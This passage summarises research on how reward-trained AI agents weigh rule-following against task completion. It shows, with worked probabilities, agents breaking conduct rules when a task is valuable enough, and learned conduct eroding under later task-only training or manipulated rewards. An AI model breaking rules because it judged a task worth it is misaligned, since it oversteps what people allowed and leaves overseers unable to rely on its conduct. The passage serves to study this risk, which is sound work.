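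An agent that always completes its task does best in a closed test environment that rewards nothing else. Its whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. Giving the agent a fixed weight for conduct avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose the agent gives conduct a score of 5 and completes the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(5 − v)),

where v is the score for the task. If v is 3, it breaks the rule about 12% of the time, and if v is 10, about 99% of the time. A valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even where people never reward breaking it.

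Brennan and colleagues compare these agents with one that learns by counting which action people reward in each kind of situation, a process they call *socialization*. With enough experience, the agent's behaviour comes to match what people reward, and its copies inherit what it has learned.

Later training can undo this. Suppose that an agent starts with one imaginary reward for each action, to represent its initial uncertainty, and then has 100 experiences in which people reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times. It now chooses the task, and so breaks the rule, with probability 11/102, or about 11%. If it moves to a test environment that rewards only the task, this probability rises to 36% after 40 more experiences and 50% after 80. With 1,000 earlier experiences in the same proportions, reaching 50% would take 800. More socialization therefore gives more protection, but violations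 increase long before the agent's usual choice changes. Later training changes an agent even faster if it remembers only recent events.

Brennan and colleagues consider an outright prohibition for rules where a single violation would be disastrous. No later experience can undo such a prohibition, which is a drawback if the prohibition is mistaken. In their experiments with small neural networks, both the training target and the memory of past experience affected the results, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

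In their model, what agents learn depends heavily on the people who provide the rewards. If users reward bad conduct, or someone manipulates the rewards, agents will learn to behave badly. A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), makes AI reproduction depend on whether people reciprocate. In its model, selection favours no alignment at all if targeting falls below a minimum accuracy.

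A simpler calculation shows why accuracy matters. Suppose that being helpful costs an AI 2 units and that a reward is worth 10. People reward a helpful AI with probability a and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − a. Being helpful pays only if

10a − 2 > 10(1 − a),

which requires a to be more than 60%. In a tool registry, where an edited description can attract ten times as much use without making the tool any better, rewards could easily be less accurate than that.
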